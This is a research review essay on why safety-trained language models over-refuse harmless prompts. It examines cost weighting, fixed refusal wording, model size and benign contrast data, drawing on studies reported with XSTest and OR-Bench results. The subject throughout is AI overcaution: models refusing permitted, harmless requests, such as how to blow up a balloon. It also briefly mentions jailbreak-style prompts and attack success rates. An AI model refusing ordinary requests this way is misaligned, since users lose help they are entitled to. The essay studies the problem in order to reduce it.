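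*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on average cost. One requires high confidence that the model is safe, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs. Neither necessarily reduces over-refusal, since a stricter safety requirement can raise the penalty.

### Why a single weight does not pick out a topic

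A single cost ratio sets the same threshold for every prompt. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) proves that the optimal threshold is the same for every subgroup of the data. Yet models refuse harmless questions about drugs far more often than harmless questions about gardening.

A uniform refusal threshold can affect topics unevenly if the model is less certain about some than others. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability of harm to a harmless question about poison and 1% to one about tomatoes. If training penalizes harmful answers and needless refusals equally, the model answers both questions. If it penalizes harmful answers nine times as heavily, the model refuses only the question about poison. The heavier penalty explains why the model refuses at 20%, but not why it assigns 20% to a harmless question. That could come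 from missing benign examples or from pretraining.

The bell-curve model from the first section shows how large the effect could be. The table assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and uses the best threshold for each cost ratio.

| Discrimination (d') | Harmless refused, 1:1 | Harmless refused, 1:9 | Harmful refused, 1:1 | Harmful refused, 1:9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23% | 76% | 77% | 99% |
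| 2.5 | 11% | 36% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 98% | 99% |

When training penalizes answering a harmful prompt more heavily than refusing a harmless one, the model refuses about three-quarters of the harmless prompts on a topic where it struggles to tell the two apart, but only 7% on a topic where it distinguishes them well. With equal penalties, the same model would refuse far fewer harmless prompts on every topic, which is the best case for blaming excessive pressure to refuse. But reducing that pressure would also let through more harmful prompts, especially on the topics where the model struggles. Adding harmless examples that contrast with harmful ones could improve the model's ability to tell them apart.

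The calculation treats d' as fixed, so it may understate the harm from weighting. A heavier weight also enlarges the updates from harmful examples. If these updates push harmless prompts toward refusal, as *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* argues, the weight could reduce d' as well as lower the threshold.

#### Llama 2's switch to the safety score

A weight can affect one topic more than others if it varies from prompt to prompt. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives each case its own threshold to account for errors being worse in some cases than in others. A developer might reasonably do the same for chat models, because helping someone make a nerve agent is much worse than helping someone shoplift.

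In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes a reward that varies in this way. It combines a safety score R_s and a helpfulness score R_h, both between 0 and 1:

- The reward is R_s if the prompt has a safety tag or if R_s is below 0.15.
- Otherwise the reward is R_h.

Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses and rewarded responses to them for safety alone, not helpfulness. Suppose a tagged question is harmless and a helpful answer scores 0.80 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness, while a refusal scores 0.98 and 0.05. The refusal gets the higher reward, even though the answer is safe and much more useful. Meta converted the scores to log-odds and then rescaled them. Before rescaling, the refusal leads by about 2.5 points.

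The second condition applies to any prompt. On Meta's safety test set, 55% of unsafe responses scored below the 0.15 cutoff. Of all the responses below the cutoff, 89% were unsafe. The other 11% were safe, but training would have penalised them too.

This reward could make a model refuse prompts because of their topic without making it more cautious in general, but only if harmless prompts had safety tags and refusals scored higher for safety than good answers. Llama 2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the model's supervised fine-tuning data could have produced the same refusals.

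### The wording of refusals

Two safety data sets with identical prompts can train a model to follow different rules. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each safe response into a refusal statement (such as apologizing and saying the model can't help) and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They then trained models on either part or both.

The models were base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on 1,024 Alpaca instructions and the same 256 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts came from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a public data set whose responses mostly open with a refusal followed by a reason. A larger Llama model rewrote the responses for each condition, changing as little as possible. No condition added benign contrasts.

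The false refusal tests were XSTest's safe prompts and OKTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. For the harmless prompts, the table shows refusal rates calculated from Kim and Kim's compliance rates.

| Model and safety responses | XSTest safe refused | OKTest refused | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
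| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Statement and rationale | 61% | 59% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 52% | 56% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 29% | 40% | 2% | 6% |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | |
| Statement and rationale | 51% | 45% | 1% | 0% |
| Statement only | 44% | 47% | 5% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 25% | 23% | 4% | 6% |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | | |
| Statement and rationale | 56% | 49% | 1% | 3% |
| Statement only | 50% | 44% | 1% | 0% |
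| Rationale only | 32% | 31% | 0% | 3% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Statement and rationale | 63% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 69% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Rationale only | 35% | 24% | 3% | 3% |

Removing the refusal statement cut false refusals in all four models, by 24 to 32 percentage points on XSTest and 18 to 22 on OKTest. In one example, the Llama model trained on both refusal statements and rationales refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on rationales alone explained how, but still warned against blowing up a house.

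#### Better discrimination or a higher threshold?

For Llama and Mistral, the models trained on rationales alone answered more of the MaliciousInstruct prompts, so some of the improvement might come from a higher threshold for refusing. But d' is unreliable when rates are this close to zero, and the difference also depends on which judge classifies the responses. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, these two models answered only 2% and 0% of the prompts.

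Kim and Kim also tested the models on four harder sets of harmful prompts, some of which disguise the request. On average, Llama answered 20% of these after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on both parts, while Mistral answered 15% and 16%. When these averages are combined with the XSTest results, d' rises from about 0.5 to 1.4 for Llama and from 1.0 to 1.7 for Mistral. The models had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which a change in weight alone wouldn't achieve.

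A model trained on rationales might lecture the user without formally refusing, which could have misled the judge. Kim and Kim guarded against this by counting partial refusals and evasive advice as refusals. Five people also labelled 550 responses from the Llama model trained on rationales. They found that it complied with 74% of the XSTest prompts and 58% of the OKTest prompts, compared with the judge's figures of 71% and 60%.

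Several other explanations also failed. Rationales are longer than refusal statements, but they kept most of their advantage when the researchers cut each one to its first sentence, making the two about equally long. The conditions also ranked in the same order with up to 2,048 safety examples, and when two safety examples were put in the prompt instead of being used for fine-tuning. In that last test, Llama refused 19% of the XSTest prompts when the examples contained only rationales and 48% when they also contained refusal statements.

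#### The effect of a fixed opening

Adding a refusal statement probably did so much damage, even with the rationale still there, because of its position. Llama refused 61% of the XSTest prompts with the statement at the start of the response, 42% with it in the middle and 40% with it at the end. The other three models also refused more when the statement came first. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

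A fixed opening makes the model's task easy because it only has to learn when to begin with that phrase. Any feature that separates the 256 harmful prompts from the Alpaca instructions is enough for this, including the topic. Once the model has written an apology, it is likely to continue with a refusal. Rationales have no common opening. One may begin by naming counterfeiting and another by naming poisoning, so the first words depend more on the request.

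Kim and Kim tested this by adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every rationale. Llama's refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, close to the 61% with a real refusal statement. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from repeating the same opening, whatever it says. If the Alpaca answers didn't include the phrase, its presence marked the harmful prompts as clearly as an apology would. Replacing the fixed refusal with 15 different versions lowered the rate from 61% to 45%, still well above the 29% for rationales alone.

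The content of the rationale also matters. Llama refused 34% of the XSTest prompts when the rationale used phrases such as "this kind of behavior", but only 20% when it named the requested action. Naming the action also reduced Mistral's refusals from 31% to 17%, although it raised the share of MaliciousInstruct prompts that Mistral answered from 3% to 8%. A specific rationale may partly make up for the missing contrast with benign examples, because a sentence about harming a person shows which part of a request to kill someone is the problem, which a bare refusal doesn't do.

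#### Tying refusals to one word

Kim and Kim then tested directly whether refusal statements could create a topic shortcut. They chose five words and trained one Llama model for each, adding the refusal statement to about 51 responses whose prompts contained the word and leaving the other responses as rationales. They tested every model on 50 harmless prompts for each of the five words.

| Word in the harmless prompt | Answered, no refusal statements | Answered, statements tied to other words (average) | Answered, statements tied to this word |
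|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

On average, tying the statement to a word lowered the share of prompts answered by 11 points compared with tying it to the other words. The individual drops are uncertain because each prompt is worth 2 points, so the drop for "kill" is about three prompts. Refusals also increased more for questions about money in general, with the share answered falling from 60% to 42% even when the statements were tied to other words. Still, the drop appears for all five words. The wording of responses can therefore help determine which topics a model refuses, which a uniform weight cannot do.

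The researchers also looked for the words that most influenced the start of a response by blanking out one prompt token at a time and measuring the change in the model's uncertainty about its first output token. In the Llama model trained on both parts, the most influential words were mainly alarming ones in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts and uninformative ones in another 24. In the model trained on rationales alone, they were words that carried the request's meaning in 78 of the 79. This fits a shortcut based on wording, but a change in uncertainty doesn't show whether a word made refusal more likely.

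The experiments show that missing contrasts can't fully determine how often a model over-refuses, because the models in every condition lacked them equally. They don't show that contrasts are unnecessary, though. Models trained on rationales alone still refused between a quarter and a third of the safe prompts in XSTest, and adding contrasts might have lowered that rate.

### Over-refusal without refusals in the training data

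If stock refusals were the only cause of over-refusal, a model trained without any should not over-refuse. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) tested this in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* by training models on harmful answers as examples of what to avoid. They fine-tuned four base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts, each paired with a harmful response that an instruction-tuned version of the model had written.

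For the Alpaca data, training raised the probability of the given answer as usual. For the toxic prompts, it penalised the model for staying close to the harmful response. The simpler of their two penalties is

−ln(1 − Q)

where Q is the probability that the model gives the harmful response. The penalty is near zero when Q is small and grows without limit as Q approaches 1. The other version also penalises tokens with meanings similar to those in the harmful response. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

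Both methods made the models much safer. Llama 7B gave 5 harmful responses to 518 test prompts when trained on 100 toxic prompts with the meaning-based penalty, compared with 80 when trained on 100 safe responses. To get the lower figure with one tenth of the data, the researchers raised the penalty's weight, λ, about 11-fold, from 0.83 to 9. A larger weight can therefore partly make up for having less safety data.

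Over-refusal still appeared. Early in training, the models refused few of the safe prompts in XSTest but were less safe. As they became safer, they refused more of these prompts. When the researchers plotted over-refusal against safety, the points for both penalties and for models trained on ordinary safe responses lay along the same curve. The pattern was similar in all four base models.

This shows that models can over-refuse even when their safety data contains no refusal text. They must have learned to refuse from another source, perhaps pretraining, since base models already refuse some harmful requests. Penalising harmful answers could make those existing refusals more likely without showing the model how to refuse.

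The result doesn't rule out missing contrasts as an explanation, because the toxic prompts had no harmless counterparts under any of the three methods. A model that refused anything mentioning killing would avoid the penalty just as well as one that judged intent. We would also expect the shared curve if the methods mainly changed the threshold for refusing and left the models about as able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the result supports the pressure explanation too.

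The result also does not contradict Kim and Kim, because wording can make over-refusal worse without being necessary for it. The ordinary safe responses in this comparison came from the approach behind Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which mostly pairs refusals with reasons. Both the penalties and Kim and Kim's change removed the refusals, but the penalties gave the model no reasons, while Kim and Kim kept them. This may explain why only Kim and Kim's change improved discrimination.

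Lu, Sinha and Varakantham did try adding contrasts, which were 3,335 harmless prompts that used words from the toxic ones. Mixtral, a model without safety training, wrote the answers. Llama 7B was less safe with the contrasts than without them, and when they raised λ to compensate, it began to answer in languages other than English. They suspect that the machine-written data degraded the model. The proportions may also have mattered, because about 77% of the prompts that shared these words now had helpful answers, so a model that judged prompts by topic alone would lean towards helping. The test measured safety, so it doesn't show whether the contrasts reduced over-refusal.

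## The case that models are too small to tell the prompts apart

A model can tell that a prompt is about killing from a word or two, but to work out whether the user wants to do harm, it has to combine the verb with its object, the setting and sometimes a stated purpose. A weak model might learn only the easier task and refuse by topic, even if its developer chose the training data, raters and penalties well.

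Capacity can mean the number of weights in a model, the share of those weights that fine-tuning is allowed to change, or the amount of computation the model does before it answers. A developer would address the first limit by using a larger model, the second by fine-tuning more of the weights, and the third by letting the model reason before it answers.

### Size within model families

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports some of the best evidence for a size effect. Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to become comparably safe. Meta also found it harder to keep both unsafe answers and false refusals low in the smaller models.

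The 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas allows a few comparisons between sizes. These are their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

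Both kinds of error fell in Qwen and DeepSeek between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that the larger models were better at telling the prompts apart. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen did no better than the 32-billion one. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, the three Qwen models refused 3.32%, 2.58% and 3.43% of the harmless prompts, with no trend. The larger Llama refused far fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one but gave unsafe answers about nine times as often, so at least part of the drop in refusals reflects a higher threshold for refusing. The larger Llama is also from a later release, so size isn't the only difference between the two.

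These size effects are much smaller than the differences between model families. On the same harmless prompts, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate was about 14 times that of Qwen-2.5-7B. Since the Qwen model also gave very few unsafe answers, 7 billion parameters seem to be enough to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones in most of OR-Bench.

Other comparisons disagree about whether size matters. *aiXamine* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3.2-3B over-refused less than their smaller versions, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters respectively, and concluded that size is important. But *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that parameter count had no effect on refusals of politically sensitive prompts, and *FalseReject* found no consistent link on its own test. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked 16 models to answer as people from various demographic groups.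 Among the early Qwen models, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, refused most. It refused 17.27% of the prompts in a task about judging offensiveness.

The evidence from newer models is inconclusive. Claude Haiku 5.5's low refusal rate on election questions shows that small models don't necessarily over-refuse on every sensitive topic. Claude Sonnet 5's extra refusals on security-related coding tasks show that a newer model can be worse than an older one.

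#### Different training at different sizes

Developers don't necessarily train every size of model in the same way. A developer who follows Meta's finding will include a larger share of harmful prompts in the smaller model's training data, which could cause more false refusals. The direct cause of the over-refusal would then be the data, which the model needed because of its size.

The style of refusals also suggests differences in training. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, while Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models barely differed in how they refused. Small models are able to apologise, so the gap between the Qwen models probably doesn't reflect a lack of capacity. The paper suggests that such differences may come from training methods, and the same could be true of differences in how often models refuse.

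### The same safety data at different sizes

A fairer test is to fine-tune base models of several sizes on identical data. Kim and Kim did this with their 256 harmful prompts and ordinary Alpaca instructions. The table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts the models refused.

| Base model | Refusal statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 32% |
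| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 25% |

The first column shows no steady trend with size, and the second shows only a weak one. The wording of the training responses mattered much more than size. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen trained on rationales alone refused 28% of the prompts, half as many as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen trained with refusal statements.

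Kim and Kim also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 15% of the safe XSTest prompts and answered 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The version they had trained with refusal statements refused 61% of the safe prompts and answered 2% of the harmful ones. Meta's version was better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, with a d' of about 2.5 against 1.8. Both versions started from the same base model, so a model with 8 billion parameters can discriminate better than Kim and Kim's version did.

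#### Larger models that refuse more

*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 base models from seven families, ranging from 2 to 70 billion parameters. Every model was trained on the same 1,800 Alpaca instructions and 200 harmful prompts with refusals, without benign contrasts. The table gives results for five of the families, before any change to the refusals. The d' values are calculated from the XSTest results, counting every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal and replacing zero errors with half an error.

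| Base model | XSTest safe refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | XSTest harmful answered unsafely | Approximate d' on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | 26% | 32% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Gemma-1-7B | 29% | 36% | 2% | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11% | 29% | 17% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 36% | 4% | 2.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 31% | 39% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Falcon-40B | 28% | 75% | 1% | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26% | 26% | 2% | 2.7 |
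| Llama-2-13B | 20% | 47% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 36% | 54% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 47% | 1% | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 71% | 0% | 3.2 |

In all seven families, the larger models refused more of OR-Bench-Hard, the opposite of what the capacity view seems to predict. But on XSTest, the larger models in every family also had a higher d', meaning they were better at telling harmful and harmless prompts apart, even though they were more inclined to refuse. The rise in d' is clearest for Gemma and Falcon. For the Llama models, it depends on one or two harmful prompts.

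Meta's finding may explain why the larger models became so cautious. If a large model learns more from each safety example, the same 200 examples will make it more likely to refuse than a small one. A fair comparison would therefore also adjust the amount of safety data until the models were equally safe.

The better discrimination on XSTest doesn't appear on every test. When d' is calculated instead from OR-Bench-Hard and the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, it rises with size only in the two Gemma families and falls in the other five. These two sets aren't matched by topic or wording, and OR-Bench-Hard may be biased against large models because it consists of prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused.

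### Could a larger model rely on the topic even more?

Some researchers also argue that extra capacity makes shortcuts worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data in which a misleading feature usually predicted the label. In one data set, most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. In another, CelebA, hair colour correlated with gender. They gave extra weight to the exceptions, such as blond men, so that every combination counted equally in training.

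On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test examples in its worst group. Larger networks fitted every training example but misclassified more than 60% of the test examples in their worst group. Learning the exceptions in the training data didn't help them classify new exceptions.

#### Why memorising favours the shortcut

A large enough model can fit all its training data in many ways. For example, it can rely on the misleading feature and memorise the exceptions, or rely on the real feature and memorise the examples where that feature is unclear. Sagawa and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear model, training favours the solution with the smallest weights, which is roughly the one that memorises less.

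The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose the data has 1,000 harmful prompts about poison and m benign contrasts. The model always recognises the topic but misreads the intent of a share e of the prompts. To fit every example, it has to memorise

- with a topic rule: m prompts
- with an intent rule: e × (1,000 + m) prompts

The intent rule needs less memorising than the shortcut once the number of contrasts, m, exceeds 1,000e/(1 − e), where e is the share of prompts the model misreads. That takes about 111 contrasts if the model misreads 10% of the prompts, but only about 20 if it misreads 2%. A larger model may be better at memorising exceptions, which helps preserve the shortcut, but it may also be better at reading intent, which reduces the number of contrasts needed to favour the intent rule.

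Sagawa and colleagues' simulations fit this account. Larger models did worse when exceptions were rare and the misleading feature was clearer than the real one, but better when the groups were the same size. On CelebA, discarding examples until the groups were equal in size left only 3.4% of the data, yet a large network trained on it misclassified just 15.1% of the group it did worst on.

#### Does the argument apply to chat models?

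The concern about memorising exceptions doesn't apply when the safety data has no contrasts, because a topic rule then fits all the data whatever the model's size. It matters more when a developer adds a few contrasts and weights them heavily. In Sagawa and colleagues' linear analysis, a model with enough capacity to fit everything reaches the same solution whatever the weights, so balancing the number of examples works better than reweighting them.

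The harm from size also depended on that extra weight. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor results on the exceptions at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues examined ordinary training more widely and found that larger models did no worse on the rarest groups. Larger pretrained models did better on the bird images and on MultiNLI, a natural language inference data set. Models trained from scratch didn't improve with size, so the benefit of size seems to depend on pretraining.

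Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) explain in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models can generalise from a small number of counterexamples, but do as poorly as models trained from scratch when counterexamples are scarce. This supports the explanation that benign examples are missing more than the view that models are too small, because even a capable model needs some examples where the shortcut fails.

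None of these experiments measured refusals, and developers often stop fine-tuning chat models before they fit every example. The memorisation argument is therefore a weak reason to expect large chat models to over-refuse more. It also doesn't explain the higher refusal rates in Si and colleagues' larger models, which were trained without contrasting examples.

### How many weights fine-tuning can change

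A model may have enough parameters to tell the prompts apart, but fine-tuning may adjust too few of them. LoRA, which Lu and colleagues used for fine-tuning, leaves the original weights frozen. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at a typical setting (rank 16) trains about 131,000 added weights instead of the original 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. Kim and Kim used QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

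If limited capacity causes over-refusal, a model should struggle to tell apart even the harmful and harmless prompts it trained on. Lu and colleagues' smallest model still refused a quarter of the harmless prompts in its training data, but it may have needed more passes through them. A researcher could separate these explanations by training with LoRA at several ranks, and with all the weights free, until each version stopped improving on the training prompts. A model that handles those prompts correctly but refuses new harmless ones has probably memorised its training data, which is a different problem from limited capacity.

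The limit can't be severe in Kim and Kim's experiments, because changing the wording of the responses greatly reduced false refusals without making any more weights trainable.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning does more computation before it refuses or answers. For example, it can write that a Python process is a program, then use that in its answer. Si and colleagues tested this by asking finished chat models to explain each question step by step before answering it.

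| Chat model | XSTest safe refused, direct answer | XSTest safe refused, explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | 52% | 46% |
| Gemma-1-7B | 48% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 7% |

The models gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of the harmful XSTest prompts under either instruction. Since the weights were the same under both instructions, these models must have been able to answer many of the prompts they refused. The smallest model gained the least, as the capacity view predicts, but five models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

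Kim and Kim found almost no benefit from a similar instruction in their own fine-tuned models. With the instruction, the Llama model trained on refusal statements and rationales refused 59% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 61%. Of the other three models trained that way, two changed by at most about a point and Gemma didn't change. These models were fine-tuned on only about 1,300 examples, so they may not have learned to reason on request.

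#### Training models to reflect

Si and colleagues then added a short reflection on the request before each of the 200 refusals in their fine-tuning data, leaving the prompts unchanged. They tested two sets of reflections, one written by GPT-4 and one written by each base model for itself. With GPT-4's reflections, all 15 models refused fewer harmless prompts on both XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, while unsafe answers to harmful XSTest prompts rose by at most 3 percentage points. Llama-2-70B had the largest drop in refusals on XSTest, from 36% to 4%.

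This is good evidence that missing contrasts aren't the only cause, because the models improved without any. It is weaker evidence that extra computation helped, because many of the reflections may be only a sentence long. In GPT-4's example, about killing a neighbour's dog, the only reflection before the stock refusal is that problems with pets need safe and legal handling.

Adding a reflection also moves the refusal away from the start of the response, and in Kim and Kim's experiments that change alone reduced false refusals. Si and colleagues could have separated the effect of position from that of reasoning by putting an equally long but uninformative passage before the refusal.

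Their results don't support their conclusion that larger models over-refuse less after this training because they can make better use of the reflections. On OR-Bench-Hard, the largest model in each family still refused more than the smallest. On XSTest, the largest model improved more than the smallest in six of the seven families, but in all six it had also started with more false refusals to remove.

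#### Reasoning models

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains models to consult written safety rules in their reasoning before they answer. Si and colleagues cite it as reducing over-refusal and improving resistance to attacks on safety training. But the method adds safety rules as well as reasoning, so it doesn't show the effect of reasoning alone.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less when the researchers fixed its reasoning text, so the model hadn't fully decided before it began to reason. Reasoning could therefore correct a first reaction to the topic, but it can also lead the model to refuse needlessly.

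Comparisons of released reasoning models show no consistent benefit from reasoning. On *FalseReject*'s test, DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.53% of the harmless prompts, while OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview answered far fewer. DeepSeek-R1's low refusal rate may partly reflect a high threshold for refusing, since its smaller versions often answered toxic prompts unsafely in the 2026 audit. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about its effect.

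Methods for making reasoning models safer seem to face the same trade-off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several. SafeChain reduced refusals of benign requests but gave little protection against harmful ones, while R2D refused harmful requests reliably but often refused many more benign ones. The paper's own method had the best balance, although it still over-refused in some settings. It encourages the model to make its safety decision before it starts reasoning, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models over-refuse because they decide too early.

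### Do contrasts help larger models more?

The capacity view predicts that training on benign contrasts helps larger models more. If small models can't tell the prompts apart, the contrasts should mostly make them more willing to answer everything, while larger models should learn the distinction from the same data.

Existing studies only partly test this prediction. Kim and Kim varied model size along with the wording of refusals, and Si and colleagues varied it along with reflections, but neither added contrasts. Lu and colleagues added contrasts, but fine-tuning on them clearly improved discrimination only in the middle-sized of three models. Refinement improved discrimination in the smallest model too, so that model could learn more of the distinction than ordinary fine-tuning had taught it. *FalseReject* fine-tuned models of several sizes on harmless prompts that look harmful, but testing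 the prediction also requires an equal amount of generic benign data at each size.

A direct test would take small and large base models from one family and train each with the same harmful prompts, adding either contrasts or the same number of ordinary instructions. The benefit of contrasts at each size is

benefit = d' with contrasts − d' with ordinary instructions

The capacity view predicts a larger benefit in the large model. Measuring the difference would take many test prompts. In the refusal-trigger study, a single gain in d' had a standard error of about 0.6 with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The difference between two such gains would have a standard error of about 0.85 with the same number of prompts, or about 0.27 with ten times as many.

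The test should also vary the number of contrasts. By the memorisation argument, a small model that misreads intent more often may need more contrasts. If its d' rose to match the large model's as the number grew, the problem would have been too few contrasts. The best evidence that the model was too small would be if it stopped improving at a lower d' than the large model, even after learning to answer the contrasts in its training data.

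## Experiments that keep the harmful data fixed and add benign counterparts

Several research groups have added benign counterparts to a fixed set of harmful data, or run close variants of that experiment. Their studies differ in what else changed and in how closely the test prompts resembled the added counterparts.

### More harmful data without contrasts

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied only the amount of harmful data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and between 100 and 2,000 harmful prompts, mostly paired with refusals written by GPT-3.5. A few hundred harmful prompts made the model much safer, but false refusals rose as more were added. With 2,000 harmful prompts, about 9% of the data, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

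The ordinary instructions didn't prevent this, even though they outnumbered the harmful prompts ten to one. Bianchi and colleagues speculate that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest. Their experiment can't confirm this because none of the runs added such examples. The lack of these examples also doesn't explain by itself why the number of harmful prompts matters, since a rule of refusing by topic fits 100 harmful prompts as well as 2,000. The additional prompts may have strengthened that rule or made the model more likely to refuse in general.

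*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested the effect of removing benign data from WildJailbreak, the data set of harmful and benign prompts it introduced. Some of the prompts are plain requests, and others have the form of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, for example by setting up a role-play. Models trained on only the harmful prompts over-refused, whether those prompts were plain, jailbreak-style or both. A model trained on the full data set became much safer without over-refusing. However, leaving out the benign prompts removes examples of helpful answers as well as contrasts with the harmful prompts, so adding ordinary instructions instead might have prevented over-refusal just as well.

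### Two hundred prompts from XSTest

Yuan and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect of the contrasts in a small experiment in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. Their method teaches a model to break off a harmful answer at any point by training it to say "sorry" after every token of a harmful response. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones. Compared with standard safety training, the method cut the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8% but raised the false refusal rate on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%.

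After 200 XSTest prompts were added to the training data, the model's false refusal rate on the remaining prompts was only 18.0%, but attack success rose to 13.2%. The added prompts made up only 0.3% of the data, far too little to dilute the refusals. The model had already trained on 60,000 ordinary instructions, and another 200 of those could hardly have had the same effect, so the content of the XSTest prompts must have mattered.

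The test was easy, though, because XSTest has 25 safe prompts of each type and the model had probably trained on about 20 of them before being tested on the rest. If all 200 added prompts were safe, only 50 remained for the test. A refusal rate of 18% would then be nine refusals, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 31%, which is still far below 64%.

Lu and colleagues also added XSTest prompts to fine-tuning, but their 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to answer even those prompts. Yuan and colleagues' model was almost 50 times as large and started with far more false refusals. Either difference could explain why the contrasts helped it more.

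### Teaching a model to refuse political persuasion

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a topic shortcut and then tried to remove it. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda, manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics, as a company might want from a civics tutor. Before the training, the model refused only 9.47% of the persuasion prompts, so most of its later refusals must have come from the new data.

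The model wrote its own training refusals. The researchers told it to refuse each harmful prompt and used a classifier called WildGuard to check that it had. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to refuse 8,009 prompts (19.88%). Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79. In some versions of the data, the researchers instead gave each failed prompt a neutral refusal taken from another prompt.

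After four passes through the retried data, with no benign examples, the model refused 84.75% of the persuasion prompts. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests also fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, while its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Few XSTest prompts concern politics, so a shortcut based on political topics can't explain most of this increase. The training seems to have made the model more inclined to refuse in general.

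#### Same event, different request

The researchers generated harmless prompts about the same events or institutions as the harmful ones, so a model cannot distinguish them by topic alone. In one pair about the Australian Border Force and Australia's 2020 refugee policy, the harmless prompt asks what role the agency played in carrying out the policy, while the harmful one asks the model to argue that the enforcement was malicious.

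The prompts also differ in form. In both pairs the paper prints, the harmless prompt is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something. A model could learn to answer questions and refuse instructions, just as Joshi and He's models learned to rely on the words people used when editing examples. Automatic generation can also introduce factual errors. One of the two harmless prompts asks about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened.

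The paper refers to its data sets by abbreviations:

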